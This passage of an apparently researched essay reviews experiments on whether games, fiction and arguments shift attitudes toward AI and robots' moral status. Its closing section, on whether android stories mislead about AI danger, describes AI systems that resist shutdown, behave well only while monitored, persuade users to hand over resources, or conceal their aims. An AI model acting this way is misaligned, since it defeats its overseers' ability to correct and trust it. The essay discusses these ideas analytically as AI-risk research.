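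Readers also found the article hard to believe, rating its believability 2.51 out of 5 on average. But that can't fully explain the missing effect. In the first experiment, 271 people read about the life and slaughter of a farmed pig, which they found far more believable (4.32), and taking the pig's perspective had no overall effect on their moral attitudes either.

### How empathy can rise without changing attitudes

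Ladak and colleagues nevertheless report that perspective taking improved attitudes to emulations *through* empathic concern and self-other overlap. These are indirect effects. A researcher calculates one by multiplying two numbers: how much the instruction changes empathy, and how much moral concern goes up with each extra point of empathy. Whatever the instruction does by any other route is the direct effect, and the two add up to the overall difference between the groups:

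total effect = indirect effect + direct effect

Suppose that perspective taking raises empathy by 1 point compared with staying objective, and that each point of empathy adds 0.5 points of moral concern. The indirect effect is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. But suppose that staying objective also adds 0.5 points of concern, because calm readers think harder about whether it matters what a mind is made of. People who took the emulation's perspective don't get this increase, so their direct effect is −0.5. The total effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the two groups end up with the same attitudes.

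The real estimates, converted into points on the seven-point scale, are similar. Perspective taking added about 0.3 points through empathic concern and 0.2 through self-other overlap, but subtracted about 0.6 by other routes. The total is about −0.1, which matches the gap in the table. Ladak and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the negative part, that people who stay objective may conclude through reasoning that a mind's material is morally irrelevant. The two indirect effects were significant only in comparison with the objective group, not with the group given no instruction.

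The apparent benefit of objectivity could instead be a by-product of the calculation. The researchers randomly assigned people's instructions but not how much empathy they felt, and someone who already cared about emulations would naturally feel sorrier for one in a factory. If that accounts for part of the link between empathy and moral concern, the estimated indirect effect is too large and the direct effect too negative, because the two must add up to roughly zero. Ladak and colleagues advise caution about this part of their analysis, and the path through self-other overlap to moral concern lost significance when they controlled for personal distress, age, politics and other differences.

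The same problem affects claims about games. If the players who felt closest to Kara also favoured AI rights most, that would not prove that empathy with her changed their views, because they may have favoured AI rights already. Something else in the game could also have pushed opinion the other way. Researchers can tell whether a game changes minds only by measuring its total effect, comparing players with people who did not play.

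### Seeing a robot in the mirror

Imagining a robot's feelings is different from seeming to have its body. In *Embodiment into a robot increases its acceptability* (2019), Ventre-Dominey, Gibert and colleagues gave people a headset that showed the view from cameras in a robot's eyes. A mirror 20 centimetres in front of the robot showed participants its face where they would expect their own. They spent a few minutes moving their heads and watching the reflection.

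Each participant tried both iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a three-year-old child, and Reeti, an armless robot that looks like a cartoon character. One robot copied the participant's head movements. The other stayed still in the first experiment and moved independently in the second. Sixteen people took part in each experiment.

Participants rated how likeable each robot was, from 0 to 100, before and after the sessions. They rated closeness only afterwards, using overlapping circles like those in the emulation experiment. In both experiments, they ended up preferring the robot that copied them and feeling closer to it than to the other, whichever robot it was. Some reversed their original preference.

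Ventre-Dominey and colleagues report that likeability rose when the movements matched and fell when they did not, but their before-and-after tests for particular conditions are for the falls (*p* = 0.012 and 0.044). Some of the difference may therefore come from irritation with the robot that did not match. The researchers encouraged participants to keep moving their heads to get a response, and a robot that does not respond to someone for several minutes is easy to dislike. Closeness was clearly greater with the matching robot, but it was not rated beforehand, so it is unclear whether it rose with one robot or fell with the other.

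The researchers also checked whether participants had projected their own minds onto the robot. Participants answered 15 questions about their habits and opinions, such as whether they arrived at meetings on time, and later answered the same questions about each robot. Their answers about themselves did not correlate with their answers about either robot.

Two members of the team also tried using touch to make people feel embodied in a robot. In *Insights on embodiment induced by visuo-tactile stimulation during robotic telepresence*, Farizon, Dominey and Ventre-Dominey (2021) used the same robots and mirror, but stroked the participant's face with a paintbrush while the participant saw a brush stroke the robot's face. When the strokes matched, the 24 participants felt more strongly that the robot's body was theirs, that they were where it was, and that they controlled it, but they did not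 like it more or feel closer to it. The researchers conclude that feeling embodied in a robot is not enough to change social attitudes, although their Bayes factors of about 2 are only weak evidence for no effect.

Moving the robot seems to matter more than feeling present in its body, though this compares different groups of people. That might favour games, since a player makes Kara walk and fight. But the player uses a controller and watches her from outside, which is very different from seeing her face in a mirror.

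Even a large rise in likeability would not mean that people thought a robot had moral status. Neither team asked whether it would be wrong to damage the robots or whether they could feel anything. The 2019 researchers wanted to make robot helpers acceptable, and people who accept a helper may simply be happier to use it.

### Rivers, companies and a professor

Other researchers have given people information instead of a machine's viewpoint. The survey about 11 possible rights for AI, *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020), included an experiment of this kind. In it, 1,270 Americans rated the rights on a five-point scale before and after reading one of four randomly assigned sets of illustrated cards. Reading the cards took just over a minute and a half on average.

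The most effective cards gave examples of non-human legal persons, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River, and raised readers' support for AI rights by 0.44 standard deviations. Cards explaining that legal personhood isn't limited to humans raised support by 0.28, and cards about experts' disagreement over what personhood requires raised it by 0.14. The least effective cards showed that women, enslaved people and children have had fewer rights than other humans, and raised support by 0.13.

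That last result raises doubts about *Detroit*'s comparison of androids with enslaved and segregated people. Lima and colleagues suggest that their participants didn't connect past injustices against humans with the situation of machines. The comparison might work better in a game, because a story is much more moving than a few cards of legal history. But the game's designers can't assume that players will make the connection.

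No group answered twice without reading any cards, so the difference between the best and worst cards, 0.28 points on the five-point scale, is more trustworthy than any single rise. Even with the effective cards included, no right went from average disagreement to average agreement. Participants favoured protection from cruelty from the start, and the cards did little to change their view.

The cards about non-human legal persons changed opinions most on entering contracts, suing and being sued, and holding assets. Companies can already do all of these, and people don't have to believe that companies have feelings to accept this. People may therefore have become more open to legal rights for AI without granting it any moral status.

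Another experiment, the fourth study in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025), was directly about consciousness. Its 200 participants watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. They then wrote about why the professor's arguments were probably true, saw a picture of a humanoid robot called Erica, and answered questions about robots like her. The table shows the average answers on scales from 0 to 10, with *d* calculated from the published test results.

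| Question | "Could be conscious" video | "Could not" video | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could robots eventually have conscious minds? | 6.36 | 3.02 | 1.26 |
| Comfortable in a shop with robot staff | 5.11 | 3.88 | 0.45 |
| Comfortable in a restaurant with robot staff | 5.19 | 3.71 | 0.51 |
| Interested in a robot as a companion | 3.50 | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Do robots blur the line between humans and machines? | 5.06 | 4.08 | 0.35 |
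| Do robots threaten human safety? | 4.21 | 4.33 | −0.04 |
| Do robots threaten jobs? | 6.09 | 6.35 | −0.09 |

The effect on belief in machine consciousness is about three times the largest *d* for that belief in Boch's *Detroit* experiments, but it probably overstates the argument's influence. Asking people to write in favour of a claim just before rating it encourages them to agree. Every group also watched a video, so the professor who argued against robot minds may have lowered belief as much as the other raised it.

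People who watched the more favourable video were happier to have robots around, but the study did not measure whether they thought robots deserved moral concern. The closest measure was where they chose to have the researchers donate a dollar. Fifty percent of the people who watched that video chose the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, compared with 40% of the others, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.20). Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers described the society as promoting the development of human-like robots and did not mention protecting them.

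Another study by De Freitas and colleagues shows the skepticism about robot minds that an argument has to overcome. People looked at the same photograph of a woman and rated how much she seemed to have consciousness and a soul. The average rating was 8.60 out of 10 when the researchers said she was human and 1.68 when they said she was an advanced robot. Without a story like Kara's, looking human did little to convince people that the robot had consciousness or a soul.

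### Concern for the machine itself

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,702 people in all, that bear more closely on moral status. Participants read about an invented digital assistant called Corion. In some versions, Corion could feel; for instance, it took intense pleasure in a cool breeze and stayed content long afterwards. In others, it could not sense or feel anything. The researchers also varied whether Corion was autonomous, meaning it could choose its own goals and turn itself on.

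Participants largely believed the descriptions. In the second experiment, they rated Corion's capacity to feel at 69 out of 100 when the description said it was sentient and at 6 when it said it was not. All participants also answered questions about robots and AI in general, such as whether damaging them without their consent is wrong. In the last and largest experiment, with 1,451 people, the sentient version raised moral concern for robots and AI in general by a *d* of about 0.28, and the autonomous version raised it by about 0.24.

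These effects are much smaller than the change in what people believed about Corion, but reading about one invented assistant did affect how people thought AI in general should be treated. Describing Corion as both sentient and autonomous added little. The clear difference was that people cared less after reading about a Corion that was neither. Everyone read a description before answering, so the version with neither trait may have lowered concern rather than the others raising it. The autonomous version also made people slightly more likely to see AI as harmful, while the sentient version had no consistent effect on that.

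On these results, argument and description shift beliefs about machine minds more than empathy does, and information does more than empathy to raise support for legal rights. Sharing a robot's movements seems better at producing closeness. The comparison is less certain for moral concern, because Ladak and colleagues had only about 90 people per group. Pauketat and colleagues found effects of around 0.25, and reliably detecting an effect that size takes about 250 people per group. Perspective taking could therefore work as well as a description of sentience and still have shown no effect in Ladak and colleagues' experiment.

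No participant in these experiments both heard an argument and took a machine's point of view, although each might strengthen the other's effect. A reader who doubts that software can suffer has little reason to care about an emulation, even if they vividly imagine its day at the factory. A researcher could test this by showing people one of the professor's videos before they read the article. If perspective taking raised moral concern only after the video in favour of robot minds, that would suggest *Detroit* works best on players who already think a machine might feel.

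Showing people a machine's mistreatment can also reduce their moral concern for it. In the sixth study by De Freitas and colleagues, 519 people read about robots that nobody could distinguish from humans. Some also read that people sent the robots to die in radioactive mines. Moral concern for the robots averaged 35 out of 100 in that group, compared with 51 among people who read nothing about death and 49 among people who read that the robots wore out naturally. Participants who read about the mines also thought the robots were less able to understand harm.

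The researchers think people deny machines a mind to avoid feeling uncomfortable about using them. But the participants weren't using the robots, and some may simply have inferred that nobody would give a robot built for a deadly mine the capacity to suffer. Either way, players might not sympathize with Kara over her servitude unless they saw it from her point of view. The study can't show whether that would be enough, because no participant saw the mine from a robot's point of view.

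The machine's body and behaviour also matter. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked 1,163 people how wrong it would be to harm various AIs. The answers depended most on whether the AI had a human-like body and good social behaviour, such as cooperating and recognizing emotions, both of which Kara has. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports an experiment with 720 people in which a chatbot's immoral actions reduced moral concern for both that chatbot and chatbots in general. A violent android in a game might have the same effect, but the participants were judging an assistant rather than a character in a story.

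All of these studies relied on what people said. *Moral Concern for AI* describes a game in which 498 Americans could earn a small bonus by harming GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, in each of three rounds. It vividly simulated suffering if they harmed it and thanked them if they didn't. Participants generally doubted that AI can suffer, but they harmed it in an average of 1.4 rounds, a little under half the time. Refraining meant giving up money, unlike throwing the ball to an excluded AI agent. Some may have wanted to avoid reading about pain, or preferred to be thanked. Others may have thought there was a small chance that the suffering was real and that a few cents wasn't worth the risk.

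## How large and lasting are the effects of games and science fiction on attitudes?

Researchers have tested games about refugees, poverty and immigration far more often than games about androids. Unless *Detroit* or *Nier* is unusually persuasive, it should change attitudes about as much as other games about social questions do. Experiments with science fiction add some evidence about attitudes toward robots. None of the studies in this section used *Detroit* or *Nier*.

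### The average effect of a game

*Video Games and Attitude Change* (Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis, meaning it averages the results of the available studies. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples. The average effect was 0.24 across 101 results for explicit attitudes, which are the opinions people give when asked. It was 0.36 across 18 results for implicit attitudes, which are quick associations that researchers often infer from how fast people sort words or pictures.

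An effect of 0.24 is small. Studies that find nothing tend to stay unpublished, which can inflate an estimate like this, but Kolek and colleagues found that the impact here was negligible. They also judged half of the studies to be at high risk of bias, and a meta-analysis cannot correct for that by adding more studies with the same faults.

The figure for implicit attitudes is the less reliable of the two, and recent experiments have not supported it. In *A Path Out*, people who played as a Syrian refugee had more positive explicit attitudes toward refugees than a control group (*d* = 0.47) and more empathy (*d* = 0.54), but their implicit attitudes did not differ significantly (*d* = 0.22). These tests were one-tailed. A two-tailed test of the difference in explicit attitudes gives *p* ≈ 0.04, which is only just significant.

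Kolek, Šosvald and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Positive Attitudes Through Narrative-Driven Digital Heritage Games*, report a similar pattern from Sarajevo. They had 116 school students play either *We Grew Up in War*, about children in the Yugoslav wars, or an unrelated card game about the environment. The war game took about 23 minutes and improved explicit attitudes to refugees (*d* = 0.33) but had no significant effect on implicit ones. On the explicit questions, players' feelings about refugees changed significantly, but their beliefs and willingness to act did not. If *Detroit* works the same way, it should increase players' liking for androids more than their belief that machines could be conscious.

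The 2025 paper also distinguishes games whose viewpoints agree from those whose viewpoints conflict. The children in *We Grew Up in War* all describe the same hardship, and Kolek and colleagues warn that players with strong opposing views may dismiss such a game as one-sided. Most of the earlier research on games with several viewpoints, which covers subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, used games with conflicting viewpoints and found changes in explicit attitudes fairly consistently. *Nier* also has conflicting viewpoints, since the player first hears that the machines feel nothing and later hears their thoughts. *Detroit* combines the two types, since Kara and Markus give much the same account of what humans do to androids, while Connor starts out on the side of the police.

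### Playing a border inspector

A game can also shift attitudes away from the view its story seems to favour. In *Papers, Please* (2013), the player is an immigration inspector in a fictional authoritarian country. Travellers bring passports, permits and often sad stories. The inspector must spot forged or missing documents, and if he works slowly or makes mistakes, he earns too little to feed his family.

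In *Game Perspective-Taking Effects on Players' Behavioral Intention, Attitudes, Subjective Norms, and Self-Efficacy* (2018), Peña and colleagues randomly assigned people to play the game as the inspector or to play another game in a similar style, and compared their answers before and after playing. Those who played as the inspector became less willing to help immigrants, less confident that they could, and less inclined to think that the people around them would want them to help. The researchers controlled for how far each person favoured inequality between social groups.

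A replication in Spain, *Game perspective-taking effects on willingness to help immigrants*, found that playing the inspector reduced both willingness to help and attitudes toward helping. People who played a newspaper editor instead did not change. Willingness to help is the only measure that fell in both experiments, so it is the best-supported result.

The travellers' stories may be moving, but the player's job is to keep the queue going and avoid penalties. That fits the theory of identification. Another possible explanation for the loss of confidence is that players had just experienced how little room an official has to be kind.

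Either way, the player's role matters as well as the game's subject. Connor is the closest equivalent to the inspector in *Detroit*. Playing only his chapters might reduce sympathy for androids, much as the start of *Nier* might reduce sympathy for machines. Boch's participants all played as Kara, so her experiments could not have detected such an effect.

### Playing poor, or watching someone else do it

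An advertising agency designed *Spent*, a free online game from 2011, to increase empathy for poor people. The player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 who has to get through a month. If the car breaks down, paying for the repair may leave too little for the rent, but taking the bus may make the parent late for work and get them fired.

In *Playing below the poverty line*, Roussos and Dovidio (2016) suspected *Spent* might backfire. Players make all the decisions, so they might conclude that poor people control their situation too, and blame them for it. The psychologists randomly assigned 227 American adults to play *Spent*, watch a recording of someone else playing it, or play a game about protecting a town from natural disasters. The table shows the average answers afterwards, adjusted for age, gender, income and political views.

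| Measure | Disaster game | Played *Spent* | Watched *Spent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic feelings (1–5) | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.49 |
| Belief that people can control whether they are poor (1–6) | 3.21 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| Warmth toward poor people (1–50) | 32.40 | 34.34 | 36.43 |
| Support for anti-poverty policies (1–6) | 4.18 | 4.44 | 4.72 |

The watchers differed significantly from the control group on all four measures, while the players differed only on empathic feelings. Roussos and Dovidio conclude that playing *Spent* had no positive effect on attitudes to the poor. But on every measure, the players' average was about halfway between those of the control group and the watchers. Playing raised warmth by a *d* of about 0.20, and watching raised it by about 0.42. The effect of playing is close to the average in the meta-analysis, and an experiment with about 75 people per group would detect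 an effect of that size only about one time in four.

The gap in warmth between players and watchers is also about 0.2 standard deviations. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, so the experiment gives little reason to think that playing has no effect or that watching is definitely better. It does count against the assumption that playing must be more persuasive because it is more active.

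Players felt more in control of what happened than watchers did (3.42 against 2.53 on a six-point scale), but they blamed the poor no more than the control group did and, if anything, slightly less.

The evidence for a backlash comes from a second experiment, in which 47 students at an Ivy League university played either *Spent* or *Garbage Dreams*, a game about recycling in Cairo. At least a week earlier, they had answered questions about meritocracy, the belief that people succeed through ability and effort. Among students who believed in it least, those who played *Spent* were more likely to think poor people were responsible for their poverty. They also felt less warmth toward poor people, by 1.48 points on an 11-point scale, or about 0.9 standard deviations. *Spent* had no significant effect on students who believed strongly in meritocracy.

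So *Spent* seems to have backfired among the people who started out most sympathetic to the poor. But this result is fragile, because detecting an effect that depends on a second trait takes a large sample, and this one was tiny. The meritocracy questions also did not measure a single belief very reliably. *Garbage Dreams* puts the player among Cairo's poor rubbish collectors, so it may itself have increased sympathy for the poor, which would make *Spent* look worse by comparison.

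*Research uses simulation game to alter beliefs about poverty* (2020) describes a larger study, in which researchers including Wiwad and Aknin invited about 600 students to a laboratory and had one of two groups play *Spent*. The players became more aware of causes of poverty outside a person's control and less supportive of economic inequality, the opposite of what Roussos and Dovidio feared. With about 300 people per group, the study could reliably detect effects of roughly 0.23, so it could have found a benefit that the smaller experiments were likely to miss.

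The comparison between playing and watching also had a different result in Colombia. In the online experiment from *In Someone Else's Shoes*, Colombians either played a game as a Venezuelan migrant or watched a documentary about Venezuelans crossing the border on foot. Both made people more altruistic toward Venezuelans than a control group, but only the game significantly increased trust. The documentary told a different story from the game, so the content may explain some of the difference. Roussos and Dovidio's method is a better model for a study of *Detroit*, because they showed watchers a recording of the same game.

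### What this means for games built on choice

*Detroit* gives players much more control than *Spent* does. Nobody in Roussos and Dovidio's experiments finished the month in *Spent* with enough money for the next rent, however well they played. In *Detroit*, good decisions and quick reactions can get Kara and Alice to safety, and a flowchart after each chapter shows that other paths were available. A player could reasonably conclude that what happens to an android depends on what it does.

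That conclusion could weaken sympathy. Someone who judges other androids by Kara's escape from her programming might think that those who keep obeying haven't tried to escape, or don't mind obeying. If Markus's revolution fails, they might blame his tactics more than the humans who fired on the crowd. The comparison with poverty is limited, because many people already blame the poor for their situation, while few have any opinion on whether androids deserve theirs. Players may also blame themselves, rather than Kara, for her failures.

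Designers face a trade-off when deciding how much choice to give players. A player who could have chosen otherwise has more reason to feel guilty when a character suffers, but also more reason to think the suffering was avoidable. Players of *Nier* can't refuse to kill the machines, so they have less reason to feel guilty, but they also can't easily blame the machines for being killed.

Researchers could test the effect of control with *Detroit* by hiding the flowcharts from half the players and asking everyone whether androids are responsible for their own situation. If Roussos and Dovidio are right, the players who see the flowcharts should be more likely to say yes.

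One of their results is also discouraging for games about androids such as *Detroit*, because no player belongs to the group in the story. In the first experiment, *Spent* increased warmth mainly among players who were themselves below the poverty line, by 7.0 points on the 50-point scale. It made almost no difference among the others (0.1 points). The difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06), so it may be due to chance.

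### How long do the effects last?

Most experiments on games measure attitudes within minutes of play. The most encouraging exception is the study of 600 students. Five months after playing a game that takes about ten minutes, its players still gave more weight to outside causes of poverty and supported inequality less.

Players of *Spent* can learn facts about real life, such as how a missed shift leads to a missed rent payment, and remember them after their feelings fade. News about rents and wages may then remind them of what they learned. *Detroit* lacks this advantage because its players learn facts about fictional androids.

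Other results are more mixed. Kolek and colleagues' 2025 review describes research on two games about climate change. Players' explicit attitudes changed with both games in the short term but with only one in the long term, and the research had no control group. *Eternagram* (2024) reports an experiment with another climate game, a text adventure that ran on ChatGPT. Players who were more worried about the climate than others beforehand mostly remained so. The researchers also infer that the game moved players toward its view in a lasting way, because attitudes during play correlated strongly with attitudes afterwards. But the two would correlate this way even if the game had no effect, since people who worry about the climate in one conversation usually worry about it in the next.

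All of these games are much shorter than *Detroit*. *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* reports an experiment closer to the way people play at home. For two months, participants played the crime game *Grand Theft Auto V*, the life simulation *The Sims 3*, or nothing, and the researchers tested them again two months later. Of 208 statistical tests on aggression, empathy, mood and other traits, only three showed a significant harmful pattern, fewer than the ten or more expected by chance alone.

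The study measured general traits, which are probably harder to change than an opinion on a subject the player has rarely thought about. Its result is still a reason not to estimate the effect of a full playthrough by scaling up the effect of a 20-minute game in proportion to playing time. In their meta-analysis, Kolek and colleagues report that longer play was associated with larger changes in implicit attitudes, but they do not report the same for explicit attitudes.

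### Science fiction about robots

Studies of science fiction deal with machines directly, and some measure how people react to a real one. Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, had 75 people read a short story, a leaflet, or nothing before meeting Telenoid, a pale, legless robot with a human-like face and stumps for arms. Robots that look almost human often make people uneasy, an effect known as the uncanny valley.

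According to OnFiction (2015), people who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than the others did. The facts in the leaflet did not have that effect. The story's effect transferred from a fictional robot to a physical one in the same room. This is an easy case for transfer, however, because the story was about Telenoid itself, whereas most real AI is nothing like Kara.

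The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so its estimate of the effect is probably too large. It also measured only liking, not moral concern.

Stein and Banks compared favourable and unfavourable portrayals of robots in an experiment. They treat watching a robot on screen as a kind of social contact, which could reduce or increase prejudice much as meeting a member of another group can. The portrayals produced small changes in how people thought of robots and in how close they were willing to be to humanoid ones, but many of the participants' beliefs and attitudes did not change. On this evidence, friendly and hostile robots can both change attitudes, so the effect of *Detroit* on a player may depend on whether Markus protests peacefully or violently.

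Other research looks at stories people already know. *Optimus Primed* (Banks, 2020) examines how robot characters in the media relate to how people think about and judge robots, and describes villains and heroes "from Ultron to Wall-E" as shaping those perceptions. This approach covers years of films and games, which no experiment can do. But a link between remembering robots fondly and judging a robot kindly would be a correlation. Self-selection could again explain it, because people who like robots may watch more films about them and remember the lovable characters better.

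Fiction should shape attitudes most when people have little else to base them on. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* describes it as unsurprising that most people get their attitudes to robots from popular media, given how few household robots there were in 2009. That argument still holds for androids, but it is weaker for AI because many people now use chatbots regularly and can compare stories with their own experience. Results from 2015 may therefore overstate how much a story about a thinking machine would change attitudes toward AI today.

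People can also gain experience of robots without owning one, such as through the online videos that Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) studied in *I saw it on YouTube!*. They note that people readily see human qualities in robots and may do so even more when someone abuses one. That would help a game in which the player watches Todd mistreat Kara. But it conflicts with the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues in which reading about robots sent to die in mines reduced concern for them. Seeing one robot suffer may affect people differently from reading about a policy.

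The political debate about autonomous weapons raises the same question about fear. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots," and the media illustrate the story with images from films. On the politics site Good Authority, Young and Carpenter describe their survey experiment testing whether science fiction influences that debate. Such an experiment can randomly vary what people see or read in the survey, but not which films they grew up with. If fans of *The Terminator* are more opposed to such weapons, that is still a correlation, even when the data come from the same survey as the experiment.

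### What to expect from a full playthrough

A reasonable estimate is that a full playthrough of *Detroit* or *Nier* raises players' moral concern for real AI by about 0.2 standard deviations, measured soon afterwards. That is slightly below the meta-analysis's average for explicit attitudes. The games' length and quality could make the effect larger, but half of the studies behind that average are at high risk of bias, and sympathy for fictional androids may not transfer to real AI.

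An effect size of 0.1 may be more realistic after several months, though the study of *Spent* shows that effects don't always fade. Confirming an effect that small would take almost 1,600 people in each group.

These figures are very uncertain judgments. The immediate effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.4. The results for *A Path Out* and *We Grew Up in War* make the upper part of that range credible, and those for *Papers, Please* are why it includes negative values. The effect on liking androids is probably larger than the effect on moral concern, because in Sarajevo feelings changed more than beliefs. The effect on support for legal rights may be close to zero. The research on games provides no baseline for the effect on fear of AI, and even the direction of that effect is uncertain.

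An average effect of 0.2 standard deviations could also mean either that every player became slightly more concerned or that one in ten shifted by two standard deviations and the rest did not change. The second pattern would fit the *Nier* player who felt the game had made them more compassionate, but the average effect in an experiment would still look small. Playing as an android for many hours may raise moral concern no more than reading a short description of Corion, the invented digital assistant, did.

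## Do stories about android persons give a misleading picture of AI danger?

Some critics of AI fiction suspect that stories about android persons give people the wrong idea of what to worry about, because the androids turn on humans for the same reasons a mistreated human might. A player could pick up this idea from *Detroit* without becoming any more or less worried about AI. Nobody appears to have tested this on players of *Detroit* or *Nier*, and both sides rely on argument and on readings of the stories.

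### How androids become dangerous in *Detroit*

In "The Hostage," the opening chapter of *Detroit: Become Human*, Connor confronts the first deviant the player meets, a household android named Daniel who has murdered John Phillips and taken his daughter Emma hostage, according to the Detroit: Become Human Wiki. Daniel had found out that the family was going to replace him. Kara attacks Todd because he is about to hurt Alice. Markus has a kind owner, but he joins the other deviants only after the police have shot him and he has woken up in a landfill. *Becoming Human?* (Dehnert and Leach, 2021) describes the game's androids as frequent victims of physical, verbal and emotional abuse, whom people also blame for unemployment.

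The peaceful route ends when people recognise the androids as persons. According to Digital Trends, non-violent protest and sparing human lives raise public opinion of the androids, while violence lowers it. In the happiest ending, soldiers surround the last protesters, and Markus kisses North, another rebel leader. The president then tells the soldiers to stand down, and the androids get their freedom.

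*Detroit* tracks how far Connor has strayed from his programming and calls this "Software Instability." It rises when the player picks empathetic answers and tries to save lives. So a machine that is slipping out of its makers' control in the game is usually becoming kinder, whereas people who worry about AI risk would treat the same loss of control as a warning.

### The objection

The critics' argument can be set out like this:

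1. An AI system can be dangerous without suffering, resentment or a wish for freedom.
2. A story in which danger comes from mistreatment hides that possibility from its audience.
3. Players take some of their ideas about real AI danger from such stories.
4. So players may learn to look for the wrong signs.

The argument that these stories mislead depends on three claims, one about AI, one about stories and one about players. Critics tend to leave the claim about players unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. If all three hold, a player might look for misery or anger in a chatbot and relax after finding neither, or might assume that an AI is safe as long as people treat it well.

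### Danger without a grievance

An AI can obviously harm people without resenting them, as when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian. People dispute the stronger claim that an AI could deliberately work against people on a large scale without any grievance.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), which collects risks from earlier research, describes how an AI whose goals conflict with human ones may resist attempts to shut it down. It may work out when people are monitoring it and behave well until they stop, or persuade users to give it resources. The AI doesn't need to feel pain or anger to do any of this. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes the same point about AI used as a tool, which could help destroy the world, for instance through nuclear weapons, without having feelings. According to Wilbin's summary of a 2025 interview, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence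 Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the danger lies in people's inability to steer a being vastly smarter than they are.

The distinction is much older than these sources. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 compared intelligent machines to slaves. Wiener set aside the cruelty of slavery because he did not expect anyone to feel responsible for a machine's welfare. He was interested in a different problem, which is that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a more intelligent slave insists more on doing things his own way. *Detroit*'s writers use the same comparison but focus on the cruelty.

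A precaution against AI suffering may not reduce AI danger. Martin Ford, who writes about AI and automation, told GamesRadar in *How realistic is Detroit* that a conscious machine could suffer, so people might choose to build less intelligent or non-conscious robots for many uses. Removing consciousness would prevent mistreatment, but a non-conscious system could still pursue a harmful goal. Although Ford did not claim otherwise, a player who thought that only suffering machines rebel could easily mistake his proposal for a safety measure.

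The two kinds of danger can look alike, which weakens the objection a little. A machine might resist being switched off because it wants to live, as Kara does, or because being off would stop it from finishing its task. Someone who learned from *Detroit* to be alarmed when a machine resists shutdown would be right to be alarmed in the second case, but would mistake the machine's motive. The story is a worse guide to a system that seems content and cooperative while it conceals what it is doing.

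Settling whether an AI without feelings could become dangerous in the stronger sense requires experiments on AI systems, not studies of games. For example, researchers could give an AI a goal that conflicts with its instructions and check whether it deceives its testers when nobody has mistreated it, either in reality or in the test's story.

### Why fiction might mislead people who don't believe it

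Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, makes the best-known argument against reasoning from AI stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). In his experience, people mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time when advanced AI comes up, and he gives several reasons why such stories are a bad place to start.

Stories about AI can mislead because writers choose events that make a good story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning, however likely that may be. Writers also have to pick one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another a 20% chance.

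Those details make a story a very specific guess. Yudkowsky measures this in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. He treats the future in *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, or one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible futures (about 1 followed by 30 zeros). Ninety-eight bits of evidence would narrow those down to four, and two more would pick out one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to get a scenario onto the shortlist, and a person who begins by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step. Someone who asks whether androids will revolt as they do in *Detroit* makes the same mistake, by assuming that the machines will have human bodies and human motives and will fight in the open.

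Yudkowsky thinks people treat a film like a historical case from some other planet: it is "not believed, but it is available." Audiences did not believe the *Terminator* films, for example, and nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. He caught himself treating fiction this way when he indignantly defended a character from a Vinge novel as "crippled" before remembering that the man did not exist.

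Yudkowsky also describes how people can generalize from a few vivid characters. People who have seen three Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, expect anyone with a computer connected to their brain to be cold. In the same way, a player who has met Kara, Markus and Luther, an android who protects Alice, could come to see AI in general as gentle and wronged, attributing human motives to it on the evidence of three fictional characters. Yudkowsky lists the variety of possible AI minds among the topics people stop discussing once somebody brings up a film.

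His targets, however, are mostly films that present AI as a danger. He complains that they turn the subject into "Us vs. Them," with everyone asking who will win and who should win, and this applies to *The Terminator* at least as well as to *Detroit*. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that serious writers on AI risk reject the robot uprising and stress indifferent AI over hostile AI. It attributes the popular image to malevolent machines such as Skynet in *The Terminator*. Malice is as human a motive as a wish for freedom, so if *Detroit* misleads players by giving machines human reasons to fight, films that frighten people with malevolent machines are misleading for the same reason.

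Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, show how widespread the uprising theme is. From a survey of 300 fictional and nonfictional works, they identify four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. Whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on control over the AI. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their identity, hope for freedom from work but fear becoming redundant, and hope that AI will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will stop needing each other. They also hope for power over others but fear that AI will turn against its makers.

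Dihal has also argued in a lecture that these hopes and fears belong together, because machines would need humanlike qualities to do what people hope for, and the same qualities would allow them to refuse. Kara, for example, can look after Alice because she cares about her, and she disobeys Todd for the same reason. On this account, kind treatment would not remove the danger, since a well-treated android could still say no.

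There is less evidence that such stories matter outside fiction. Cave and Dihal argue that ideas about AI can influence how people build and regulate it even when those ideas are far removed from the real technology. Classifying 300 works shows what writers imagine, but not what audiences take from them. Yudkowsky cites his own conversations and psychological research on priming, in which glimpsing a word influences later judgments. Several of the best-known priming results have since failed to replicate.

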